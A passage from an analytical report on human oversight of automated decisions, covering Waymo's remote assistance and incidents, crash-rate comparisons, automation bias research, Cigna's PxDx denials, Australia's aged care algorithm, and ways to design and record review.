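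### Sense, predict, plan, act

A driverless taxi repeats four steps many times a second.

1. Sense: cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings, and software picks out cars, people, signs and lanes.
2. Predict: the software estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds.
3. Plan: it compares possible paths and speeds and picks one that is safe, legal and makes progress.
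4. Act: it sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor.

The sensors then pick up the results of the car's actions, and the cycle starts again. When a woman stepped into the road, the software detected her, predicted that she would cross the car's path, chose braking as the best plan and braked.

If a car replans ten times a second, it makes 36,000 plans an hour, so no one could review them all. Reviewing only the important ones would be too slow. A message between a Waymo car and a helper in the US takes about 0.15 seconds each way, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). If the helper takes one second to understand the picture and answer, a car going at 30 mph will travel about 17 metres before the answer arrives.

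### Automation levels and the safe stop

Engineers classify vehicles with a scale from SAE International, a standards body. Level 0 means that the driver does all the driving. The other levels work as follows:

| Level | What the vehicle does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | Drive the rest |
| 2 | Controls both | Watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment |
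| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Sit in the driver's seat and take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives itself in all conditions | Nothing |

Many carmakers sell Level 2 systems, while Level 5 vehicles don't exist yet. At Level 2, the driver has the monitoring job that the National Research Council criticized in 1983. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony wears down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Waymo's taxis are Level 4, so nobody inside has to watch the road.

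A Level 4 vehicle may drive itself only under certain conditions, called its operational design domain. These can include a mapped area, certain types of road and certain weather. If the vehicle can't continue within them, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over and stopping.

Stopping is not always safe. A driverless taxi that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance. A delivery robot on a pavement has an easier task because it is light and slow and can usually stop where it is. It could still trap a wheelchair user at a dropped kerb, though. The available crash comparisons for driverless vehicles cover cars on public roads, so they don't show how safe pavement robots are.

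### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance is help given by a distant person to a vehicle that asks for it. At Waymo it works in five steps.

1. The car meets something its software can't settle, such as an odd obstruction, and sends a question.
2. A helper looks at the car's camera feeds and sensor data, as the newsletter Changing Lanes explains.
3. The helper answers the question or suggests a path.
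4. The car's software uses or rejects the advice, according to a Waymo letter that Futurism quotes.
5. The car drives on, still using its own sensors.

The car also keeps monitoring the road while it waits, and the problem may clear up before the helper answers. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the arrangement to phoning a friend and says the software resolves the vast majority of such situations without help.

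In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes the car. Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide use it. Tesla told Senator Markey's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Delay matters more when a car is driven remotely, and the senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make it dangerous. At 10 mph, a car covers about 1.3 metres in that time. Waymo has a rule against remote driving, with a limited exception. Its US staff can prompt a car stopped on a motorway to creep out of the traffic lane at 2 mph, according to The Verge.

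The helper's answer is a form of prior review, but a person reviews only the actions for which the car's software requests help. If the software misreads a scene without detecting any uncertainty, it sends no request. There are also few helpers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

About half of Waymo's helpers work overseas and need only a local driving licence. Senator Markey criticises this in his report, which also found that messages to and from these helpers take longer, at 0.25 seconds each way. All seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their cars request help. That figure would be more useful than the helpers' location, because it would show how much each service depends on them.

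### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Even when the sensors were working, faulty predictions could lead the software to treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and to move the car out of the way.

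The first known case was on 22 September, the same day that a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus near students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the fault that month while investigating a rise in such events. By 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case, every affected car had a software fix. Waymo's cars drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks, based on NHTSA's figure of two million miles a week for the fleet.

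Waymo refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts. It argued that a software update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December, it recalled 3,067 vehicles. The recall was mostly paperwork, since Waymo owns all the cars and had already updated them.

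The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

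In this case the car would probably have done better without human review, since it had already stopped. The companies told Senator Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice, but the Waymo car followed the dangerous advice it received. In his report, the senator asks whether a slow connection or a helper without a US licence might be to blame. The helper was in the US, so the complaint about overseas staff is less relevant here. Investigators have not yet established why the answer was wrong.

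The case also supports the engineer Philip Koopman, who argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a Waymo car could be said to drop to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it asks for help. The comparison isn't exact, because a Waymo helper can't hit the brakes as a Level 2 driver can. Still, "advice" understates a person's contribution when the car moves because that person said it could.

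Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by late January, including some after the recall (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March (The Straits Times, 2026, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

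### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a helper to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

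City officials described more serious disruption at a hearing in March. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026). Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. The company apologised, but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many helpers it had for each car.

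Remote assistance usually works with few helpers because cars run into trouble at different times, but a power cut affects them all at once. Suppose 70 helpers were on duty, each answer took 30 seconds, and 1,500 cars asked for help at the same moment. The last car would wait nearly 11 minutes. If only 15 cars had asked, they would all have had an answer in 30 seconds.

Waymo could have hired enough human reviewers for the worst day, but they would have had little to do on other days. It chose instead to give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively and with less need for human review. That seems right for junctions that the software can handle, but it removes a check, so the change will be safe only if the cars are good at crossing dark junctions.

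Stalled cars also need people on the spot. At a shooting in 2026, a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and drive it into a parking garage, which took just under three minutes in total, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). San Francisco officials complained that such work takes emergency crews away from their duties, and Waymo accepted the point.

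### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, Freedom Bunker reports. Waymo paused its freeway service and recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 vehicles. It said in its filing that the cars might fail to recognise a construction zone, or might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second explanation resembles the school bus fault, in which a sensible aim, keeping out of a bus's way, also overrode a more important rule.

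Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Several officers had to block its way with their vehicles.

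On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports. Waymo stopped its freeway service in other states too. It filed a new recall over closed lanes while still working on the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

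Because the cars share software, a single mistake can recur across the fleet, unlike one careless driver's mistake. A good fix can spread just as quickly. After an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road on 20 April 2026, the company restricted its cars and updated the entire fleet the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). The school bus and freeway cases show that a quick update may not fix the problem.

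### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Researchers need the number of crashes per mile, not just these failures, to tell whether Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had also put more cars on the road, and its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

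The newest figures are Waymo's own and cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The best independent check is the IIHS study from July 2026, which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counts crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

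| Source | Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | Airbag opens in any vehicle | 82% | 77–85% |
| IIHS | Likely to be reported to the police | 68% | 59–75% |

The intervals are rough calculations from the number of crashes. They show how much chance could have affected each result, but not the effect of a bad method. The first is wide because it rests on only about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

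Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 88 per cent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than human drivers, according to a comparison summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were almost as large when Waymo was compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have more safety features. The comparison isn't fully independent, because Waymo worked on it with the insurer Swiss Re.

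Waymo produces its own crash figures, which is an obvious concern, but it publishes the underlying data, and its methods have passed peer review in papers such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82 per cent. That agreement is reassuring, although both studies rely on crash reports that the companies file themselves.

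Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, so it raises the crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

The IIHS counted only the crashes it judged a person would report, which were 22 per cent of the 736 it considered. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to make a similar judgement about the companies' crash descriptions and got about 27 per cent. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, the reduction would fall from 68 to about 60 per cent.

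Driverless crashes are less likely to injure someone, partly because many of the cars are empty. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it, whereas a human-driven car always contains at least one person who could be hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42 per cent of the gap between the share of driverless crashes that injure someone and the share of human-driven crashes that do. Fewer injuries are a benefit even when they result from empty seats rather than better driving. The airbag figure, which depends much less on who is in the car, shows the same 82 per cent reduction.

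The results also vary by city. The IIHS found only 35 per cent fewer crashes than for human drivers in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. This doesn't contradict the IIHS figure, because the two measure different outcomes over different periods.

Driverless cars also crash in different ways from human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking by driverless cars could cause part of the difference. Jang found no sign of this in the data, but couldn't rule it out. Even a careful driver has limited control over being hit from behind, and Waymo's own figures show a smaller improvement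 for rear-end crashes than for most other types, with 48 per cent fewer causing injury.

Waymo's human benchmark includes all drivers, even drunk and tired ones. The comparison suggests that replacing the average driver with a Waymo car would reduce crashes on the city streets where Waymo operates. It doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. The benchmark also excludes freeways, so it can't be used to argue against California's ban.

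Crash rates leave out some failures. The cars that passed school buses and entered closed freeway lanes didn't hit anyone, so those incidents don't appear in the crash figures. An ambulance arriving 40 minutes late doesn't appear in them either. Waymo's cars could therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still need to stay off freeways until the company fixes a particular fault.

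### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying passengers in driverless, modified Model Y cars in Texas in 2025. Some of its robotaxis have had human backup drivers, according to International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*. The company also sells a system called "Full Self-Driving", but a person must supervise it constantly.

Tesla launched the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin on 3 September 2026. The next day, NHTSA opened an audit covering about 1,000 vehicles to find out how Tesla had decided that the car met federal safety standards. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) reports that 45 Cybercabs were registered in Texas at the time.

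Tesla says that the Cybercab is safer than a human driver, but outsiders can't check this the way they can for Waymo. The IIHS notes that Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, and without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate. Tesla also gave Senator Markey no figures for the communication delay between its cars and its remote staff. This delay matters more for Tesla than for Waymo because Tesla's remote staff can drive the cars.

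### Permits, crash reports and recalls

Regulators can't approve every braking decision a car makes, so they approve or restrict the vehicle and its operator and then require reports on what happens. In the US, manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal standards and need no permission from NHTSA before selling or using it. A vehicle that doesn't meet the standards needs an exemption, which can cover up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox obtained one in August 2026 for its cars without steering wheels. Tesla hadn't applied for one for the Cybercab. Other countries typically require clearance before a new model goes on the road.

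California also requires its own approval for driverless taxis. The state's DMV and Public Utilities Commission regulate them, and cities can't, Baron explains in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The permits limit where a company may operate. In November 2025, the DMV extended Waymo's area to the entire Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025).

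Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 gave the DMV power to impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet. They also let police cite the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, Freedom Bunker reports. The freeway ban is a good example of a useful targeted restriction, because it stopped the dangerous use but left the taxis running on ordinary streets, where the evidence for their safety is strongest. If the DMV could only have withdrawn the whole permit, it might have waited longer to act.

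After launch, regulators depend on reports from companies. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. According to NHTSA (2026), a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 after the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle. The child had minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

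The order works less well for events that aren't crashes. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't trigger a crash report, which may be why NHTSA first learned of the Atlanta case from the media. Crash reports alone also can't show how risky a system is. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to produce a reportable event.

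Another weakness of approval before use is that the software keeps changing. An update introduced the school bus fault to cars that were already carrying passengers, and the fault spread across the fleet within weeks. A permit granted for last year's software is therefore poor evidence that this year's is safe. A regulator could require companies to retest every release against earlier failures before using it widely, but tests also have limits. Waymo tested its cars on school buses in Austin in December 2025. The following month, the car that sent the helper a question about a school bus's signals passed the bus in the same city.

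Reports of near misses and traffic violations would help regulators notice such faults sooner. Mandatory mileage figures would let regulators compare companies, and would cost very little because companies already know how far their cars have driven. Despite its favourable findings about Waymo, the IIHS thinks the current reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

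## How well human review works where it exists

Adding a person would have prevented some of the failures described so far. An editor would probably have noticed the wrong year in the earthquake alert, and a phone call to the claimant would have stopped some of Michigan's false fraud accusations. In other cases a person was involved and the error still happened, as with many of Michigan's fraud findings and the Waymo car that passed a school bus on a remote helper's advice.

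### Automation bias

The usual explanation for such failures is automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily. It leads to two kinds of error, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for security flaws. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, and an error of omission by missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. An analyst who approves a mistaken account lock makes the first kind. If she reviews only the locks the program proposes, she will also miss the thefts it didn't detect.

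Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate, according to a study cited in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). If 20 of every 100 matches had been correct, for example, the officers would have judged 60 of them correct.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI favourably. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people also skip their own checks more often when they have a lot to think about.

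*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's output. Reviewers who have a reason to be careful may therefore do better, although employers can also give experts a reason to hurry.

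### Whether people and software do better together

Automation bias is only one way for review to go wrong, since people also reject good advice. What matters in the end is whether the person and the software together make fewer mistakes than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments on this question. Two of them used the same design and equally accurate software but had opposite results:

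| Task | Software alone | People alone | People with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |

With the hotel reviews, people using the software did better than people alone but worse than the software alone. With the birds, they cut the software's errors from 27 in every 100 pictures to 10. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the software at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it.

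Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across the experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). People with software did better than people alone (0.64), but worse than either people or software alone, whichever was better (−0.23). When people were better than the software, the combination beat both (0.46). When the software was better, adding a person made the results worse than the software's alone (−0.54).

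Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same, even though almost none of the papers were in the older study. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), though the second comparison uses only 171 of the results. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding is exploratory. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

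These results suggest that a reviewer who is less accurate than the software will tend to make its decisions worse. But the people in the bird and hotel experiments had only the item, the software's answer and sometimes a note on the software's accuracy. A reviewer at a benefits office can also ask the claimant for a payslip, which may make her more accurate than the software even if she would be less accurate when both had the same file.

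### 1.2 seconds per claim

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had the expertise to review claims but apparently didn't look at the evidence. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, software called PxDx checked each claim against a list of diagnoses that justified the treatment. According to former employees who spoke to ProPublica, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former employee said it took 10 seconds to do 50.

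Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which at that speed would have taken her about 40 hours. Every month, the company sent its doctors a scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not AI. The company said PxDx covered about 50 low-cost procedures and checked claims only after treatment, so nobody went without care. It also said that denials through PxDx made up less than 1 per cent of all claims. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but wouldn't go into detail. The reply is mostly about how much harm the denials did and doesn't explain what a doctor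 could examine in 1.2 seconds.

Cost may explain why Cigna's review was so cursory. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been cheaper to pay small claims. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Proper review would have cost more than that, so a rule that forced doctors to read each file would probably have led Cigna to pay most of these claims rather than review them better.

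Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor, needed two reviews to overturn Cigna's refusal to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

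Patients have sued Cigna, and their allegations are still unproven. In 2025, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). At that stage, a judge considers only whether a claim is plausible, Courthouse News explains. According to Mondaq, Cigna had argued that it was free to use an algorithm, but the judge pointed to plan terms that required a "medical director" to decide medical necessity. The judge also found that Cigna had not used PxDx to review the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after. In October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

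### Assessors who could not overrule the software

In Australia, assessors meet older people applying for home care and gather the evidence, but two algorithms set each person's level of funding and place in the queue. The algorithms are part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, which became mandatory in November 2025. An assessor who thinks the result is clinically wrong cannot change it, although she still helps draw up the care plan, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*.

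iTnews reports that many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had got worse were put in a lower category of support. By mid-2026, the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

In October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australia's federal government, published a report on the aged care assessment tool. He wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He found no useful public explanation of how the tool turned answers into results. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that he also found the government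 had cited consultations and trials that involved earlier versions of the tool.

The Ombudsman did not measure how often the tool was clinically wrong, so nobody outside the department can say how many results an override would improve. One argument for locking the result is that the same answers then get the same funding in Perth and in Sydney, whereas assessors may differ in how generous they are. The department had also not verified that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

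When the result is locked, an assessor who can't change a bad one may be tempted to change the answers that produce it, which is harder to detect than an override with written reasons. It seems better to allow overrides, record them and check whether some assessors use them far more than others.

The government expects a new review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The Ombudsman doubted that referring errors to the department was enough and wanted the law to let assessors correct them. The Senate had already passed a bill to allow this, but the lower house had not when iTnews reported on it. In November, a Senate committee also called for the law to change, according to Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

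### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that weak review can be worse than none. He examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, meaning that a person exercises judgement when the algorithm produces a result. Most of the evidence he found suggested that people could not do what these policies expected of them. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output did not eliminate automation bias. Judges often departed from the recommendations of risk-assessment software, but frequently to detain people it had recommended for release.

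Green also argues that these seemingly harmless rules do damage, because they reassure the public that a faulty system is safe to use and move the blame from the people who chose it to the people who operate it. His example is a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the three companies behind the system also blamed its users. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. At that rate, a detective would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches from software that was supposed to save time.

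Green's argument about blame is convincing even if reviewers sometimes succeed, because even an excellent detective isn't responsible for the choice of a system with that error rate. But his claim that people can't reliably review algorithms is too broad. Green himself cites an evaluation of software that helps child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate, in which staff overrode many of the software's errors. The outside doctor in van Terheyden's case also caught a mistake, as did the reviewers who rechecked Michigan's fraud findings with permission to reject averaged wages.

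Green would also keep human review, but he proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it justify in writing why it should use one at all, produce evidence that the planned review works, and get public approval. In Detroit, such a rule would have made the 96 per cent figure public before anyone was arrested. It would be a heavy burden for a minor tool, such as one that sorts incoming mail, but Green means it for high-stakes decisions.

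### What a reviewer needs

The failures and successes point to five conditions for useful review.

1. Independent information. The doctor who corrected Cigna had read the medical record, while the doctors who signed the denials had only the software's result. A reviewer who sees nothing the software didn't see will find it hard to notice that its data is wrong.
2. Enough time to use that information. How much is enough depends on the case, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.
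3. Authority to change the result. Australia's assessors had met the applicants and still could not correct an error.
4. No penalty for disagreeing. Documents from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, reportedly set a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the length its algorithm predicted. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.
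5. A workload a person can bear. People who approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue".

Meeting four of the five conditions may achieve very little. An hour per claim would not have helped Cigna's doctors if they still couldn't open the file, and more time would not have let Australia's assessors change a result.

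Some changes to the work itself also help. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the software's reduces over-reliance. Explanations of the software's answers can increase over-reliance, and seem to reduce it only when checking an answer is much easier than doing the task from scratch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without the software, because reviewers who never do the work themselves gradually lose the skill to judge it.

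### A reviewer who accepts 95 per cent of errors

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and 1,000 of them are wrong. A reviewer looks at every decision but accepts 95 per cent of the wrong ones, so she corrects 50 errors and lets 950 through. The company can still truthfully claim that a person looked at every decision.

The reviewer may even increase the number of errors. If she corrects 50 errors but also overturns 1 per cent of the 9,000 correct decisions, she adds 90 new errors, and the total rises from 1,000 to 1,040. To avoid a net increase, she must overturn no more than about one correct decision in 180. When most decisions are correct, even a low rate of mistaken overrides can cancel out the errors a reviewer corrects.

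The company wouldn't notice this from its statistics, because she agrees with the software 98.6 per cent of the time, as an excellent reviewer of nearly perfect software would. Requiring her to disagree more often wouldn't help, because she might overturn more of the correct decisions.

A better test is to plant known errors among the real cases. If a reviewer approves 95 of 100 planted errors, the company learns that her review catches very little and can give her a break, more training or fewer cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends such tests but warns that they are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the data to judge staff. That could recreate the pressure the test was meant to detect.

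### Which errors each kind of review misses

An organisation can also choose which decisions people review. The table uses invented figures to compare four ways of reviewing the same 10,000 decisions. In every row except the second, a careful reviewer corrects 80 per cent of the errors she sees and never changes a correct decision. In the second row, the reviewer accepts 95 per cent of errors.

| Method | Decisions examined | Errors corrected | Errors left |
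|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review of everything, careful reviewer | 10,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Prior review of everything, reviewer who accepts 95% of errors | 10,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Prior review of the 1,500 least certain cases, which contain 600 errors | 1,500 | 480 | 520 |
| Appeals by 10% of people with a wrong decision and 1% of the rest | 190 | 80 | 920 |
| Random sample of 5% | 500 | 40 | 960 |

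Reviewing every case before the system acts looks best only if the reviewer stays careful through 10,000 cases, and it is also the method most likely to tire her out. Even a careful reviewer will miss errors that come from the material she relies on, such as a wage record that is wrong in both the file and the software.

Reviewing only uncertain cases saves a lot of work but misses errors in cases the software rates as certain, such as those from Michigan's averaged wages. The method therefore depends on how well the software's confidence predicts its accuracy, which somebody has to test.

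Appeals correct the most errors per case examined, because people harmed by a wrong decision have a reason to come forward. They miss anyone who doesn't know about the decision, doesn't understand it or can't manage the paperwork. US health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them, according to PBS. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for older Americans, patients appealed about 12 per cent of 3.2 million denials in 2023, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded, HEALTH CARE un-covered reports. Even if only one in ten of the other 2.8 million denials was wrong, 280,000 requests should have been approved. Appeals also miss errors in a person's favour, such as undetected fraud, because the person has no reason to appeal.

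Random sampling corrects the fewest errors directly and is likely to miss rare ones. A 5 per cent sample has a 95 per cent chance of missing a single disastrous decision among the 10,000. But sampling is much more valuable than it looks in the table. It includes errors the software made with high confidence and people who never complain, so it is the only one of the cheaper methods that can estimate how often the software is wrong. If most of the 40 errors in the sample have the same cause, such as averaged wages, the organisation can also correct the rule and reopen every case it affected.

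An organisation could also combine these methods. People could review the 1,500 uncertain cases and a random sample of 500 confident ones before the software acts, making their own decisions before they see the software's answers. They would review 2,000 cases instead of 10,000, so the same staff would have five times as long for each one. People who received a wrong decision outside those 2,000 cases would still need a way to appeal.

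## How failures are recorded

Organisations can check a sample of their software's decisions to learn how often it is wrong, but they seldom publish the results. Outsiders have to rely on four other kinds of record.

| Record | Who writes it | What triggers an entry | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Editors or a language model, mostly from news reports | Somebody publishes an account of harm | Harms that no journalist or campaigner noticed |
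| Operator's report | The company that runs the system | An event or action that the law requires it to report | Events outside the legal definition |
| Public register | The government agency that uses the system | The agency uses a system | What happened to the people affected |
| Finding of a court or regulator | Judges or officials | A complaint, lawsuit or investigation | Cases that nobody brought |

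### One case in several records

Uber's automatic suspension of drivers shows how much these records can differ. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that labels its summaries as AI-generated. The summary in its entry *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* places the suspensions in the Netherlands between 2020 and 2022.

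The Dutch authority found violations between 2018 and 2022 in a case that began with French drivers, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives the same years and describes the incidents as European.

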